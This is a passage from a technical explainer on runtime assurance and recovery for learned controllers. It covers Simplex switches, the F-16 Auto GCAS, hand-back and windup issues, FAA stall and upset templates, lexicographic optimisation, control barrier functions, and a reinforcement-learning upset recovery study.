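| 1.5 s | 0.95 | 2.3 s |
| 1.6 s | 0.995 | 4.7 s |

At ten readings a second, waiting for three alarms in a row would use 0.2 seconds of the time budget. Agia's vision-language model takes 14 seconds per response, almost nine times the whole budget.

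This calculation assumes that the policy keeps pushing in the right direction. Simplex traditionally treats the capable controller as a black box, so the switch has to allow for the worst possible command, a full push outward. The system then follows x' = x + 1. With a total delay of d seconds, the switch has to act before x passes 2e^(−d) − 1.

For a delay of 0.1 seconds, that boundary is at 0.81. For 0.3 seconds it is at 0.48, which is inside the policy's feasible set, so the switch will sometimes interrupt a policy that would have recovered unaided. For 0.7 seconds it falls below zero, and the network can never safely have control. If a designer could prove that the policy will keep pushing inward at 0.5, the boundary for a 0.3-second delay could move from 0.48 to 0.87, so even a little knowledge of the network's behaviour can give it much more room.

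### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter carries a switch of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), although it guards human pilots rather than learned controllers. It is designed to prevent crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

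Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to determine whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified controller and the roll-and-pull manoeuvre is the trusted one. The switch only has to check whether that one manoeuvre will still work from the current state, so it doesn't need a map of every recoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this an implicit definition of the safe set.

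The developers ranked the system's requirements as follows:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Collision avoidance comes last in the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them up. This ranking is also why the system acts so late, since an earlier manoeuvre would interrupt more flights that would not have crashed.

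Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

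In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in 2014, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two other types of jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this type.

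These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of rescues leaves out the times it failed to act or acted needlessly. Still, they are good evidence that a simple automatic manoeuvre can take over from a more capable controller in time. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers, for two reasons. The ground is fixed and mapped, whereas a car or a household robot has to avoid things that move. And after the rescue, control returns to a person, who can usually tell that something went wrong.

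Auto GCAS also depends on working instruments. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night flight. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a mission computer fault had left the pilot unable to see his flight path or altitude. The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that the system wouldn't have worked anyway, because it takes its data from the same computer. A learned controller and its switch can have the same weakness. If both rely on one camera, for instance, glare can cause the policy to fail and keep the switch from detecting the failure.

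The trusted controller also needs a way to move the control surfaces. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installing Auto GCAS involves new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. FlightGlobal says the work may not be finished until 2028.

### Certifying the switch instead of the network

Simplex and Auto GCAS are both forms of runtime assurance, in which a system checks a controller's commands during operation and changes or replaces the unsafe ones. Runtime assurance is appealing largely because neural networks are hard to certify. According to Hobbs and colleagues, designers in commercial aviation must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights alone can't establish this for a network.

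With runtime assurance, engineers verify the switch and the trusted controller instead of the network. This doesn't get harder as the network grows, and they don't have to repeat it whenever someone retrains the network. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The proof relies on assumptions about the sensors, the delay and the model of the aircraft, and the system will depend on those assumptions far more often if the network is poor.

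LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose a route to certification for light aircraft. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. Most of the proposal reuses existing standards:

- FAA safety guidance and a standard from ASTM, a standards body, cover the independence of the collision avoidance system from the autopilot.
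- An existing standard for terrain warning systems, RTCA DO-367, sets how much clearance the aircraft should keep from the ground.
- Guidance for systems that prevent mid-air collisions supplies the approach to needless activations and remaining risk.

A prototype connected to a commercially available autopilot produced few needless activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. These flights show that the system needn't annoy pilots much, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

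### When to hand control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design kept the capable controller disabled after a takeover until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but most alarms from a realistic monitor can be false, so the system might spend much of its time under the less capable controller. Handing control back automatically avoids this but introduces other problems.

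The simplest rule uses the same threshold for transferring control and handing it back. Suppose that in the one-dimensional system, the trusted controller takes over when x rises above 0.7 and hands control back when x falls below 0.7. Near that threshold, x rises at 0.2 per second under the learned policy and falls at 0.3 per second under the trusted controller. The system therefore keeps switching between the two near 0.7, staying within its limits but never recovering.

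The remedy is to hand back control only well inside the policy's feasible set. If the trusted controller keeps control until x falls to 0.4, the return from 0.7 takes about 0.7 seconds, and the policy can then bring x to zero. Engineers call a gap between two switching thresholds hysteresis. Thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. A wider gap also protects against new disturbances. If the policy got control back at x = 0.45, a gust that added 0.1 would push the system out of the feasible set again.

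Phan and colleagues' rover has a gap of this kind. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the switch takes over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. That distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, a safety margin of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for the blind spots between the rover's sensors. The switch hands control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover covers the extra 0.4 metres in five steps at top speed, so the switch is guaranteed not to take over again for at least four steps.

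Another rule from Phan and colleagues simulates what the network would do if it regained control. The switch returns control only if the simulation runs for a set time without triggering another takeover. This directly checks whether the network can handle the current state, but only for the simulated period and only as accurately as the model allows. They also mention a more cautious approach from earlier work, which requires the system to be safe for the next two steps whatever the controller does.

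A noisy sensor can still make the state appear to cross both thresholds, so designers often add a minimum dwell time, during which the trusted controller must keep control before handing back. A long enough dwell time also lets the effects of one switch die down before the next. Without it, rapid switching can destabilise a system even if each controller would stabilise it alone, because each keeps taking over in the middle of the other's correction. The dwell time should apply only to the hand-back, because forcing the policy to keep control for a minimum period would use up part of the 1.6 seconds available for rescue.

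Even a well-timed hand-back can lead to another takeover. A policy that always gives the same command in the same state will repeat its mistake if the system returns to that state. A well-designed switch would therefore count takeovers and, after several in quick succession, keep the trusted controller in charge, stop the system or call a person.

### Retraining the network before it returns

Neural Simplex, the design in Phan and colleagues' paper, is meant to correct the mistake before handing control back to the network. While the trusted controller is in control, the network runs in shadow mode, computing commands that the system doesn't execute. A simulation predicts the state each command would have led to. The network receives a large penalty if that state is outside the trusted controller's recoverable region, and its usual score otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then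 updates the network at every step until the hand-back.

The researchers ran the simulated rover 10,000 times among 12 obstacles. The switch took over in 456 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. They tested the network without the switch before and after retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
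| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have triggered a takeover | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million additional steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on the situations the network had been getting wrong. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other layouts.

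A second simulation involved an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. An excessive dose can't be taken back, so the trusted controller can only turn off the pump. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the researchers had deliberately undertrained it at first, which left a lot of room for improvement.

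An experiment on balancing a pendulum suggests that the penalty is important. In one version, the trusted controller replaced the network's unrecoverable commands during training, and the network learned only from the replacements. These networks gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never gave one. If a switch corrects a network's mistakes during training without penalizing them, the network may never learn where the boundary is.

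### Controllers that keep running while disconnected

Many controllers carry information from one step to the next, and this information can become misleading while another controller is in use. The classic example is an integral term, which adds up the error over time so that the controller can cancel a constant disturbance such as a steady crosswind. If the controller is disconnected, the term keeps growing even though the controller's commands no longer have any effect, a problem engineers call windup.

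If the term grows by 0.1 every second, after ten seconds it reaches 1, the actuator's full strength in the one-dimensional system. The learned controller may then begin with a violent and unnecessary push when it regains control. The usual solution is to freeze the term during the takeover, or to reset it so that the learned controller's first command matches the trusted controller's last one. Resetting it this way is called bumpless transfer.

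Learned policies can have similar problems. Some update an internal memory at every step, and some take their own recent actions as inputs. A policy that executes actions in chunks may have part of a chunk left over from before the takeover, planned for a situation that no longer exists.

The policy's leftover actions are easy to discard, but its memory is harder to handle. If engineers clear the memory, the policy starts as though the task had just begun, even though the job may be half finished. If they keep updating it with the commands the system executed, it fills with the trusted controller's emergency actions, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Either way, handing control back can itself put the policy out of distribution. One precaution is to run the policy briefly in shadow mode and check that its commands look reasonable before connecting it.

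Monitors can have the same problem. For example, the alarm in Agia's consistency monitor will still be on at the hand-back unless someone resets the monitor's running total. Phan and colleagues' experiments don't address any of this, because their networks compute each command from the current state alone.

### Adjusting commands instead of replacing them

Some designs avoid a sudden transfer. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. The change shrinks to zero as the danger passes, so there is no separate hand-back.

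Antonakis and Kraïem, in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, tested a related method in a flight simulator. A neural network trained on recorded flights predicts the aircraft's movements over the next four seconds. Ten times a second, the system adds a correction to the pilot's commands to steer the aircraft away from states where the network's predictions become very uncertain. These tend to be states unlike those in the recorded flights. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify the envelope's limits.

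In three test sequences where pilots deliberately provoked stalls, the angle of attack had reached as much as 50 degrees. With the correction, it stayed below 15 degrees. In gentle flight, the correction was close to zero. The tests covered only a few simulated sequences, and Antonakis and Kraïem leave a formal proof of stability to future work.

Gradual methods also have disadvantages. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can chatter (their output flips rapidly back and forth) and that designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify formally. It favours Simplex for systems with limited computing power, although how well the switch works still depends on how well engineers can determine where the trusted controller can recover.

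## Fixed orders of action and how to program them

A recovery controller often has several problems to correct at once. An aircraft may be stalled, banked, descending and off course, and correcting one of these can make another worse. For example, adding thrust to regain speed can push the nose up and deepen a stall. A fixed order of action settles such conflicts in advance by ranking the actions or goals, so that the controller never pursues a lower-ranked one at the expense of a higher-ranked one.

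The best-known example is the rule "aviate, navigate, communicate", which pilots learn from their first lessons. The FAA's *Fly the Aircraft First* (2015), a leaflet for general aviation, explains that aviating means controlling the aircraft's attitude, airspeed and altitude, navigating means working out where the aircraft is and where it is going, and communicating means talking to air traffic control or anyone else outside the aircraft. A pilot who cannot do all three at once should delay answering the controllers or not answer them at all.

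The leaflet's example of failure is Eastern Airlines Flight 401. In December 1972, the crew of a Lockheed TriStar became absorbed in a faulty indicator light for the nose landing gear. None of the four professional aviators in the cockpit was watching the flight path, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades near Miami. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

This rule ranks goals but doesn't list control movements. It also applies all the time, so a pilot who is busy navigating goes back to flying as soon as the aircraft starts to drift. Recovery procedures are more specific and order actions by time as well as importance.

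### The stall template

A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too large, and lift then falls. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), known as Advisory Circular 120-109A, contains a recovery template based on advice from Airbus, ATR, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer. The FAA lists the version with its 2017 changes as active. The template has six steps:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle, without letting the nose rise. Left connected, they may make changes that a busy pilot doesn't notice.
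2. Push the nose down until the signs of a stall are gone. This reduces the angle of attack, which is what ends the stall. If the control column isn't enough, the pilot can also use pitch trim (a slower adjustment that holds the nose up or down), but too much trim can make things worse or overload the structure.
3. Level the wings, so that lift points upward again.
4. Adjust the thrust as needed.
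5. Retract the speed brakes, which improves lift and the margin from another stall.
6. Return gently to the desired flight path. Pulling up too hard can cause a second stall.

Lowering the angle of attack (step 2) makes it possible to level the wings (step 3), because roll controls change the lift on each wing and work properly only when the angle of attack is low. The FAA lists leveling the wings first as a common error. Pilots may be tempted to do this because a sudden bank is alarming and easy to see.

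Thrust comes fourth because its effect depends on the aircraft. Engines mounted below the wings can push the nose up strongly at low speed, which would undo step 2, while engines mounted above the wings help to push it down. Thrust cannot replace step 2, and it is not always needed. The guidance includes a simulator exercise in which the pilot recovers from an approaching stall with the engines idling, only by lowering the nose.

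Maintaining altitude is a lower priority than all of these actions. The FAA sets no limit on how much altitude a pilot may lose during the recovery, and expects a recovery near an airliner's maximum altitude to lose several thousand feet. The order stays the same in a practice scenario that begins only 1,000 feet above the ground.

### The upset templates

Advisory Circular 120-111, the FAA's guidance on upsets, has separate templates for an aircraft whose nose is too high and one whose nose is too low. Both are for an aircraft that isn't stalled. If it is stalled, the pilot has to deal with the stall first.

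| Step | Nose too high | Nose too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle | Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle |
| 2 | Push until the nose starts to come down | Recover from a stall, if there is one |
| 3 | Adjust thrust if required | Roll the shortest way to wings level |
| 4 | When speed is rising sufficiently, return to level flight | Adjust thrust and drag if required |
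| 5 | | Return to level flight |

When an aircraft's nose is too low, the pilot has to roll the wings toward level before pulling up. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so pulling hard in a steep bank mostly tightens the turn, and beyond 90 degrees of bank it pulls the aircraft toward the ground. The FAA therefore tells pilots to wait until the wings are nearly level before increasing the load on them.

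When the nose is too high, the pilot levels the wings last, as the nose approaches the horizon. If pushing forward on the controls doesn't bring the nose down, the pilot can roll the aircraft, normally to no more than about 60 degrees, so that the upward pitching motion becomes a turn and the nose drops. The pilot may also have to reduce thrust on aircraft with engines under the wings.

Levelling the wings is thus one of the first steps in one upset and the last in the other. A program that uses these templates has to identify the kind of upset before it can choose an order. If it identifies the wrong kind, it will carry out the wrong procedure, even if it performs each step correctly. The FAA calls the templates "not strictly procedural" and gives the manufacturer's procedure precedence.

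Trainers have sometimes wanted more uniformity than this. In *Totally Relevant* (Rosenkrans, 2015), Larry Rockliff, a chief test pilot at Airbus China, recalls how an industry team wrote the first edition of the upset training aid in the 1990s. Several members objected to techniques for specific aircraft types, since one procedure for every type would be easier to teach and standardise. Some also opposed any use of trim during a recovery, because trainees in simulators often held the trim switch too long and ended up with the nose too low.

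Rockliff thinks this rule came from a flaw in the simulators. In a real aircraft, a pilot who trimmed too far would feel lighter in the seat and let go of the switch, but a simulator on the ground can't reproduce that feeling for long. Engineers who derive a fixed order from simulated recoveries could make the same kind of mistake. But in a video made for the 1998 edition, three of the team's test pilots are firm that a pilot must recover from any stall before even contemplating recovery from an upset.

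### Recovering a thrown quadrotor

In the aircraft templates, an early step usually makes the controls more effective for a later one. An early step can also provide information that a later one needs. *Automatic re-initialization and failure recovery for aggressive flight* (Faessler et al., 2015) gives an example with a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors.

Their quadrotor uses a single camera to estimate its position and speed. It does this by tracking visual features from one image to the next, and an aggressive manoeuvre can make it lose them. It then has to recover from an unknown attitude, possibly at high speed, without knowing where it is. The recovery has three main stages:

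1. Stabilise the attitude and altitude.
2. Restart the visual position estimate.
3. Use that estimate to stabilise the aircraft completely.

The order follows from what the quadrotor can measure. Gyroscopes can track its rotation without the camera, so it can stop tumbling first. A camera that is spinning or pointing at the sky gives poor images for tracking, so restarting the visual estimate before the tumbling stops would help little. Until that estimate works, the quadrotor can't measure how fast it is drifting sideways, so it can't stop the drift.

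To test this, the researchers threw the quadrotor into the air by hand. It recovered in several hundred throws, indoors and outdoors. A throw imitates a failure in fast flight reasonably well, but the rotors and sensors are all working, which may not be true after a collision.

### A sequence with exit tests

The most direct way to program such an order is as a list of steps, each with a test that decides when it is complete. The stall template already contains one, since the pilot pushes until the signs of a stall have gone. A program needs a test like this for every step. For an aircraft with its nose too low, the list might look like this, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

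1. Lower the angle of attack until it has been 3 degrees below the stall for half a second.
2. Roll toward wings level until the bank is less than 10 degrees.
3. Set thrust and drag until the speed is within its normal range.
4. Raise the nose until the aircraft has stopped descending.

The simplest program works through the list once. This is dangerous because a completed step can become incomplete again. If the aircraft pulls up too hard in step 4 and stalls a second time, the program will keep pulling. A safer program runs the tests from the top of the list at every time step and acts on the first one that fails, so a second stall returns it to step 1.

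When the bank is close to 10 degrees, a program that checks it repeatedly may switch rapidly between rolling and the later steps. Two thresholds prevent this, as they do for the hand-back. Step 2 could end when the bank falls below 10 degrees and restart only if it rises above 20.

A step may also never pass its test. A damaged elevator might be unable to bring the nose down, for instance, and the program would push forever. Each step therefore needs a time limit and an alternative. In the nose-high template, the pilot rolls the aircraft if pushing doesn't work.

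Finally, the tests depend on accurate measurements. Lal and colleagues warn that the estimated angle of attack can be wrong in a large disturbance. If it is, step 1 could end while the wing is still stalled.

### Lexicographic optimisation

A strict sequence can waste control power, because it works on one step at a time even when the actuators could do more. Lexicographic optimisation avoids this by pursuing all the goals together while keeping their ranking. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

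Let u be the command, and let J₁(u) and J₂(u) measure how badly the command fails the first and second goals. At each time step, the controller:

1. finds the smallest possible value of J₁ among all the commands the actuators can carry out, and calls it J₁*;
2. finds the smallest value of J₂ among the commands for which J₁(u) is still J₁*;
3. continues in the same way for any further goals.

The second goal gets whatever freedom the first one leaves. If only one command achieves J₁*, there is none left.

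A machine with two rotors shows how much the ranking can matter. The rotors sit on opposite ends of a beam, each 0.2 metres from the centre, and each produces between 0 and 10 newtons of upward force. Call the forces f₁ and f₂. Then

lift = f₁ + f₂

torque = 0.2 × (f₁ − f₂),

where the torque turns the machine toward level. Suppose that the controller asks for 16 newtons of lift and 1.6 newton-metres of torque. The forces would have to add up to 16 and differ by 8, so f₁ would be 12 newtons and f₂ would be 4. The first rotor can't produce 12, so the machine can't meet both demands.

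If attitude ranks first, the forces must differ by 8 newtons. The machine can then produce at most 12 newtons of lift, with the first rotor at its maximum of 10 and the second at 2. If lift ranks first, the forces must add up to 16 newtons and can differ by at most 4.

| Rule | First rotor | Second rotor | Lift | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller asks for | 12 N | 4 N | 16 N | 1.6 N·m |
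| Attitude first | 10 N | 2 N | 12 N | 1.6 N·m |
| Lift first | 10 N | 6 N | 16 N | 0.8 N·m |
| Cut each rotor off at its limit | 10 N | 4 N | 14 N | 1.2 N·m |

If nobody programs a ranking, as in the last row, the first rotor stops at its limit and performance on both goals suffers.

Attitude should usually come first because lift is useful only when it points upward. If the machine is tilted by 60 degrees, only half its lift acts vertically, so choosing 16 newtons over 12 adds only 2 newtons against gravity. Halving the torque makes turning through a given angle, from rest to rest, take about 41 per cent longer, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the torque. If the machine is upside down, more lift drives it into the ground faster. But a machine that is almost level and about to hit the ground may need lift more than it needs to correct the last few degrees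 of attitude, so the best ranking still depends on the state.

Many controllers use weights instead of a strict ranking. One might minimise the square of the lift shortfall plus w times the square of the torque shortfall, with a large w if attitude matters more. With w = 25, the two-rotor machine gets 14 newtons and 1.2 newton-metres, the same as with no ranking. With w = 100, it gets 12.8 and 1.44. At w = 2,500 the torque reaches 1.592, but no finite weight on squared errors gives the full 1.6, though a large enough weight on absolute errors does. A designer who uses weights also has to check that they still work when the errors are much larger than expected, since a large enough lift shortfall can outweigh attitude.

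However, a controller with a strict ranking will give up any amount of lift for the smallest improvement in torque, even one smaller than the sensor error. The usual solution is a tolerance, which lets the controller worsen the first goal by a limited amount to improve the second. If the controller accepts 10 per cent less torque, lift rises from 12 newtons to 12.8.

The wording of the top goal matters too. "Keep the angle of attack below the stall angle" leaves the controller many commands to choose from. If the goal is instead "make the angle of attack as small as possible", there may be only one command left, and the controller would keep pushing the nose down long after the stall had ended and never get to the other goals.

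### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function handles a different part of the problem. It tells the controller how quickly the state has to move back toward a chosen set, or how quickly it may approach the edge from inside. Let h be a number computed from the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

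h' ≥ −a·h,

where h' is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive number that the designer chooses.

Inside the set, h is positive, so the rule allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At the edge, h cannot fall at all, so the state can't leave. Outside, h is negative and −a·h is positive, so h has to rise.

To see how fast it rises, multiply h by e^(at) and call the result g. By the product rule,

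g' = e^(at) × (h' + a·h).

The rule makes the bracket zero or positive, so g never decreases. It is therefore always at least as large as its starting value, h(0), and dividing by e^(at) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−at).

If the state starts outside with h(0) = −1 and a = 1, then h is at least −0.37 after one second and −0.14 after two. The remaining distance at least halves every 0.69/a seconds. The derivation doesn't require the state to start inside, so the same rule works for both prevention and recovery.

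Recovery means getting inside the set in finite time, but this guarantee only makes the distance shrink toward zero, which it need not reach. The designer can fix this by aiming for a smaller set. In the one-dimensional system x' = x + u, the learned policy works up to x = 0.5, so the recovery controller might aim for x = 0.4. With h = 0.4 − x and a = 0.7, a system that starts at x = 0.75 gets back to 0.5 within about 1.8 seconds.

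Actuator limits are a more serious problem. The derivation assumes that some available command satisfies the rule, and often none does. For example, if h = 0.5 − x, a = 1, and the actuator pushes inward with its full strength of 1, then h can rise at a rate of at most 1 − x, while the rule requires a rate of x − 0.5. The two rates are equal at x = 0.75, and further out the system can't recover as fast as the rule requires.

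A larger a makes this worse because it requires a faster return. At x = 0.9, the actuator can satisfy the rule only if a is 0.25 or less. At x = 0.99, a can be no more than about 0.02, and at x = 1 or beyond, no positive value works. The achievable exponential rate is therefore lowest near the edge of the recoverable set, where a fast return would help most.

A controller that finds no command satisfying the rule still has to output something. Designers therefore add a slack variable, s, which measures how far the controller falls short:

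h' ≥ −a·h − s, with s at least zero.

The controller then chooses the command and the slack together, with a heavy penalty on slack. The table shows the smallest possible slack for a = 1.

| x | Rate the rule requires | Fastest rate available | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

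At 0.9, the slack is smaller than the required rate, so the system is still returning, but more slowly than required. At 1.1, the slack is larger than the required rate, so the system is moving away even under full power. The controller can therefore detect that recovery is failing by comparing the slack with the required rate, as long as its model of the system is accurate.

With several goals, each one has its own barrier function and slack. The penalties on the slacks set the goals' relative priority, like the weights in the two-rotor example, but squared penalties never produce a perfectly strict order. For a strict order, the controller can combine barrier functions with lexicographic optimisation, first minimising the slack of the top goal, then holding it at that value while minimising the slack of the next.

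In most vehicles, the command often doesn't change h' directly. An aileron, for example, changes the roll acceleration, so the bank angle responds a moment later. Designers usually add a second barrier function, h' + a·h, and keep it positive, which forces the vehicle to start slowing down before it reaches the edge.

### An order that a policy learned

In all three methods, a person writes the order down. A designer could instead put the order into the reward and let a policy learn it. Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) tried this at Turkish Aerospace in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, for the company's advanced jet trainer, the Hürjet. When the pilot activates the system, it takes control and returns the aircraft to level flight.

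The policy is a small neural network that moves only the elevator and ailerons. The company's experts thought these should be enough, so the policy doesn't use the rudder or throttle. It learned in simulation, with a model of the Hürjet, starting from states meant to cover every possible upset. Of the three reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers tried, soft actor-critic worked best.

They changed the reward in four stages. The first version rewarded the policy for bringing two angles to zero: the bank angle and the flight path angle (how steeply the aircraft is climbing or descending). The policy's commands oscillated, so the second version added a penalty for changing them quickly. This made the flying smoother, but when the penalty was too large, the policy did nothing.

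The third version imposed an order by multiplying the reward for one angle by the reward for the other, so that progress on the second earned little reward until the first was nearly right. The researchers tried both orders, and neither produced an acceptable policy, even after an automated search for better training settings. The policies could not correct the flight path without also correcting the bank angle.

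Demir and colleagues don't establish why this happened. One likely reason is that multiplying the rewards leaves very little to learn from at the start. If the reward for each angle is 0.1 out of 1, the product of the two rewards is only 0.01, and a small improvement in either angle barely changes it. This can make the order hard to discover by trial and error, even though it is easy to write as a list.

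The fourth version dealt with negative g, the force that lifts pilots out of their seats when an aircraft pushes over sharply. Earlier policies had often exposed the pilot to it. The researchers ended a training run whenever the force went below −2 g, which they describe as potentially lethal. The policy then learned to recover from a nose-high start by correcting the flight path while banked between 90 and 270 degrees, partly or fully upside down, and levelling the wings last.

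This sequence makes physical sense because an upright aircraft has to push to bring a high nose down, which causes negative g, while an inverted one can pull the nose toward the horizon, which presses the pilot into the seat. Levelling the wings also comes last in the FAA's nose-high template, although the FAA normally limits an airliner to about 60 degrees of bank. The result also suggests that a designer may not always need to specify an order, because a limit on what the aircraft may do can make one order clearly better than the rest.

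Demir and colleagues compared the policy with a conventional controller in two cases:

| Starting state | Result | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank −100°, flight path 45° up | Wings level | about 6 s | about 8 s |
| | Flight path level | about 8 s | not fully |
| Bank −30°, flight path 60° up | Wings level | about 8 s | about 12 s |
| | Flight path level | 10 s | not fully |

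In the first case, the conventional controller caused negative g but the learned policy did not. That case suits the policy's manoeuvre particularly well because the aircraft starts at a bank of −100 degrees, which is the same as 260 degrees and slightly past vertical.

The evidence behind these results is thin. All the tests were in simulation, and the paper doesn't report the number of test runs, the success rate or the altitude loss. It lists stalls and spins among the conditions the policy was trained for, but doesn't identify either of the two reported cases as a stall or spin. Experts also judged the policy across the whole range of starting states and preferred it, mainly for its faster response, but they were employees of the company.

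The paper also seems to contradict itself. In its description of the fourth reward, the reward for bank depends on the flight path, which would be an explicit order. In its results section, ordered rewards are rejected and the reward is a plain weighted sum, with 0.75 for the flight path and 0.25 for the bank. It is therefore unclear whether the policy learned the order because of the g limit, because the reward imposed it, or because the flight path had three times the weight. The second test case is also inconsistent. In the method section it starts nose-down, with no need to fly inverted, but the results give a flight path 60 degrees upward and mention a short inverted phase.

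The study is still useful as a report of a failed attempt, since researchers rarely publish those in detail. But researchers need to repeat it with a clear account of the reward and many more test cases before treating it as evidence that a learned policy can find a better recovery order than engineers can.

### Fixed orders and new conflicts

The strongest reason to fix an order in advance is that the time available for recovery can be short. In the one-dimensional example, a system at x = 0.9 under the learned policy has about 0.22 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. A computer can run through a short list of tests in far less time than that, but a system that has to predict and compare the consequences of several courses of action may not finish in time.

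A fixed order is also easier to test. Engineers can start simulations on either side of every threshold in a five-step list and check that the program acts correctly. If the decision instead depends on whichever facts seem relevant at the time, the number of possible combinations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, from 1,024 for ten facts to more than a billion for thirty.

A fixed order also helps other people keep track of a recovery. In the FAA's upset templates, one pilot flies the recovery while the other watches the speed and attitude and calls out any further divergence. This is much easier if both pilots know what should happen next. The same applies to a person supervising a robot, or to an automatic monitor that checks a recovery controller.

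The main objection is that nobody can list every conflict beforehand. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue that an autonomous system should weigh new conflicts as they arise. They propose that the system should recognise when a conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for relevant information, compare possible actions, and check whether the chosen one works.

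One of their examples is an uncrewed ship that protects a shipping lane. Pirates attack four merchant vessels at once, and the ship can reach only one in time. A ranking of duties doesn't help, because all four demands come from the same duty. In 1,000 simulated attacks, choosing the vessel where intervening would save the most ransom on average worked better than going to the nearest vessel or to the one with the highest ransom value.

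But it did best only with good information. In a second version, two of the merchant vessels could defend themselves with water cannons. A ship that ignored this sometimes protected vessels that didn't need it and left others exposed. In a third, the ship had to stop an attack and also inspect an unidentified object adrift in the water. It sent a small drone to mark the object with a beacon so that it could do both. Under a fixed ranking, it would have done only one.

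These examples show limits of fixed orders, but they don't all favour weighing everything afresh. In another of their scenarios, a ship with orders to return to port is running low on fuel while searching for a lost sailor. A ship that decides by calculation, trading rescues against safe returns, sometimes turns around after it has spotted the sailor, which most people would find unacceptable. Jones and colleagues found that a simple rule, never to abandon a sailor once spotted, performed nearly as well by the calculation's own measure.

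The simulations also assume that the relevant knowledge is available and leave out the time needed to find it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a demanding evaluation conflicts with the need for a fast response. Their process also depends on first recognising that a situation is new, which the detection methods described earlier often fail to do.

A lexicographic controller can combine the two approaches by keeping duties in a fixed order and using expected value to choose between options that rank equally, which would handle the four pirate attacks. The choice of approach can also depend on how much time is available. A pirate attack in the simulations lasts up to 30 minutes, which leaves time to compare options, whereas a stalled aircraft close to the ground has seconds. For a fast physical system, it makes sense to follow a fixed order until the vehicle is stable, and to weigh other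 options only when there is time.

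## Responses that look wrong but work

Some steps in these procedures seem to make things worse. A pilot in a stall pushes the nose down while the aircraft is already falling, and a driver whose car is sliding eases off the brakes. These responses work because a control action can have a different effect outside the envelope than inside it.

Suppose that a controller corrects an error e by pushing against it with strength k·e, and that each unit of push changes the state at a rate b. Then

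e' = −k·b·e.

Inside the envelope, the control effectiveness b is positive, so the usual correction shrinks the error. Outside, b may be much smaller, which makes that correction too slow. b may also be zero, as when a car's front wheels lock and turning them no longer changes the car's direction. If b is negative, which engineers call control reversal, the error grows exponentially, and correcting harder makes it grow faster.

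### Calculating a stall

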